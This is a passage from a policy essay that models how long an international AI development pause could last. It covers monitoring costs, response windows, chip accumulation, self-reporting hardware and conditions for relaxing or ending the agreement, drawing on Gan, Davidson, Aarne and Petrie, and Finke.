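More chips speed up the follower's own research. Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. Although the visible gap between the two countries' AI stays the same during the pause, a follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, while one that starts after two years needs 5.74 months.

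Gan's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window opens when the follower starts cheating, so the leader has to detect the cheating before the window closes. The main example assumes the leader can restart immediately.

### What monitoring must achieve, and what each side will pay

Both countries have the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, split equally unless one country breaks out. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

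| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a violation under way, and *w* the response window in months. A cheat escapes detection for the whole window with probability *e*⁻ᵐʷ and then gets 3.2. If the rival detects the cheating in time and restarts, the cheat gets 1.0. Complying pays 2.5, so cheating is not worthwhile if

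*e*⁻ᵐʷ × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

The deterrence bound is therefore that *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. This is the participation bound. Both bounds can hold only if the window *w* is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
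|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden on each country would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Before then, an agreement is possible in the model but not guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

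The monitoring in this example is also weak. On the first day, a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation in time is enough to deter cheating, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring that either country would accept, cheating would have a 51 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would accept. A government that is not sure it has judged its rival's payoffs correctly may therefore refuse an agreement that is sound according to the model.

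### Ways to buy time

Cheaper monitoring and a faster restart both help. The table gives the last month in which the agreement is worth keeping.

| Cost of monitoring | Leader restarts at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the main example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

Doubling the cost raises the minimum window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower would need to catch up even if it started cheating on the first day. A follower that started cheating after month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the 31.8-month figure does not mark a breakdown of the agreement.

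The two countries can also make the agreement more valuable by committing the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. The same cut would lower the 10 percent risk in the payoff table to 6.8 percent and shorten the minimum window to 5.44 months, so the agreement would hold until month 25.5.

Inspectors would then have to verify the safety research too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that regulators will find it very difficult to tell safety research from research that improves capabilities, since most projects will probably do some of both. It suggests making companies publish the work so that they gain no private advantage from it. But in an agreement between rival countries, the published research could also help a secret programme.

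### Why closer rivals have less time

The follower in the main example does little research of its own. At the same level of capability, it would advance at 13 percent of the leader's speed. The table shows what happens if it relies more on its own research but is still six months behind.

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time on the first day (months) | Last month the agreement is worth keeping |
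|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71%, with no diffusion | 6.0 | Never |
| 100%, with no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |

Diffusion fades as the gap closes, but the follower's own research speeds up as it accumulates chips. Deterring a follower as well equipped as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible even in that case, because it would shorten the minimum window to 3.45 months.

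China may already be closer to the United States than Gan's follower is to the leader. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If China's total capacity were also 7 percent of America's, China's own research would run at about 26 percent of American speed under the square-root rule, and the agreement would last about eight months. A comparison of two sites is weak evidence of the national totals, but Plan A would narrow the difference anyway. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), by Tom Davidson, reports that under Plan A China would have 20 percent of the world's computing power by 2040 and the United States 35 percent.

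If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement can't start.

A stronger leader doesn't always make the agreement last longer, either. If the leader expected 60 percent of the control after a race, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat, so the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

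### How firm are these dates?

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The result also depends heavily on the assumed risks. In the simulation behind the model, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the payoff table. With the simulation's risks, a leader that detected cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The agreement would work only from month 6.1 to 10.4. If AI is much less dangerous, with a 28 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days.

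Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months and the 75 percent risk at full speed. It offered both figures as examples and said it was highly uncertain about them. Doubling the 18 months barely changes the last date, which moves to month 19.1.

A more doubtful assumption is that the follower wins its strategic prize as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster than the follower's. The follower's cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

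The cost of monitoring includes resources but not the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that danger would make an agreement harder to reach. If it raised the total cost by more than about 74 percent, the two countries could not agree even on the first day.

The dates are too early, at least for Plan A, because they assume the stock of chips grows too fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months, and finds that the amount added each quarter now doubles every nine months. Under Plan A, the stock would double only every one to three years from 2034. A simplified version of Gan's equation, which puts the original date at 18.7 months instead of 18.9, gives about 23 months at the 2025 rate and about four years if the stock doubles every 18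 months. If the stock stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement would have no expiry date in this model, though better training methods could still shorten the window.

### When detection within days is too slow

Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that chips accumulated during a pause can reduce risk after it ends. A company that resumes with more chips moves faster, so it spends less time in the later, more dangerous stages. But this assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises more steeply than that, the extra chips could cause the pause to increase risk overall.

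Davidson is more worried. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while limits on software held AI back. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule implies a smaller speedup, but the burst would still take only about four days in 2040. Gan's main example gives the leader months to respond because it doesn't count chips that build up under earlier limits.

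A window of days would leave little time to decide on a response. Davidson also doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy the other side's data centres. That government would probably lose its own data centres in return, and the cheat might already have copied its new models elsewhere, so joining the race could look better than attacking. Davidson leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, which would be easier to pause. But better software can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can.

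### Chips that report on themselves

Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic about rapid detection in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The secure processors they propose for AI chips could either prove to other countries what a chip had been doing or block forbidden work under rules no country could change alone.

Their model sets the value of the agreement at 1. Keeping the agreement is better than cheating if

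*V* × (1 − *r*) × *q* < 1

where *V* is the value of winning a race, *r* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. With *V* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as *q* is below 74 percent. Near-immediate detection might keep it close to 50 percent, because the other side could start racing almost at once. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit on *q* falls to 56 percent, and even a small head start could be too tempting.

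The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe that destroys both sides. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer losing, which makes racing more attractive than the formula suggests. The formula also leaves out the cost of monitoring and any rise in *q* as chips accumulate. In Gan's model, hardware of this kind would help by making monitoring cheaper, but governments would still need time to restart.

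Aarne and Petrie mostly prefer chips that report violations to chips that block them. If one country secretly bypassed the blocks, its rival's chips would still be locked when the cheating was discovered. Blocking would be better if a cheating country could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025. Davidson's estimate of about a day in 2040 is uncomfortably close to that.

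### Planning the end

Finke considers how governments could loosen an agreement safely instead of waiting for it to collapse. A relaxation condition is a test that the parties must meet before they raise the limit on training, while a termination condition ends the agreement. Finke judges conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how much sovereignty they leave to states, how easily states can verify them and whether earlier treaties used them, in that order of importance.

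| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limit |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Governments may never create one |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |

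Progress on safety is the most relevant test, but it is hard to define. Finke describes one AI system that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose the relaxation conditions. If the parties can't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

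The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice of withdrawal when construction began would be free to respond when it finished. This timing leaves members no time to detect the construction before giving notice, though the outsider would still have to train its model after the data centre was built. Finke would not include a right to withdraw if there were no such outsider.

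The notice period is therefore meant to protect members from outsiders, not from each other. A member that cheats secretly could end the agreement in much less than five years if chips accumulate as quickly as Gan assumes. Gan suggests an earlier scheduled restart or a detection standard that gets stricter over time. Finke's agreement would need something similar, or a limit on the total number of chips.
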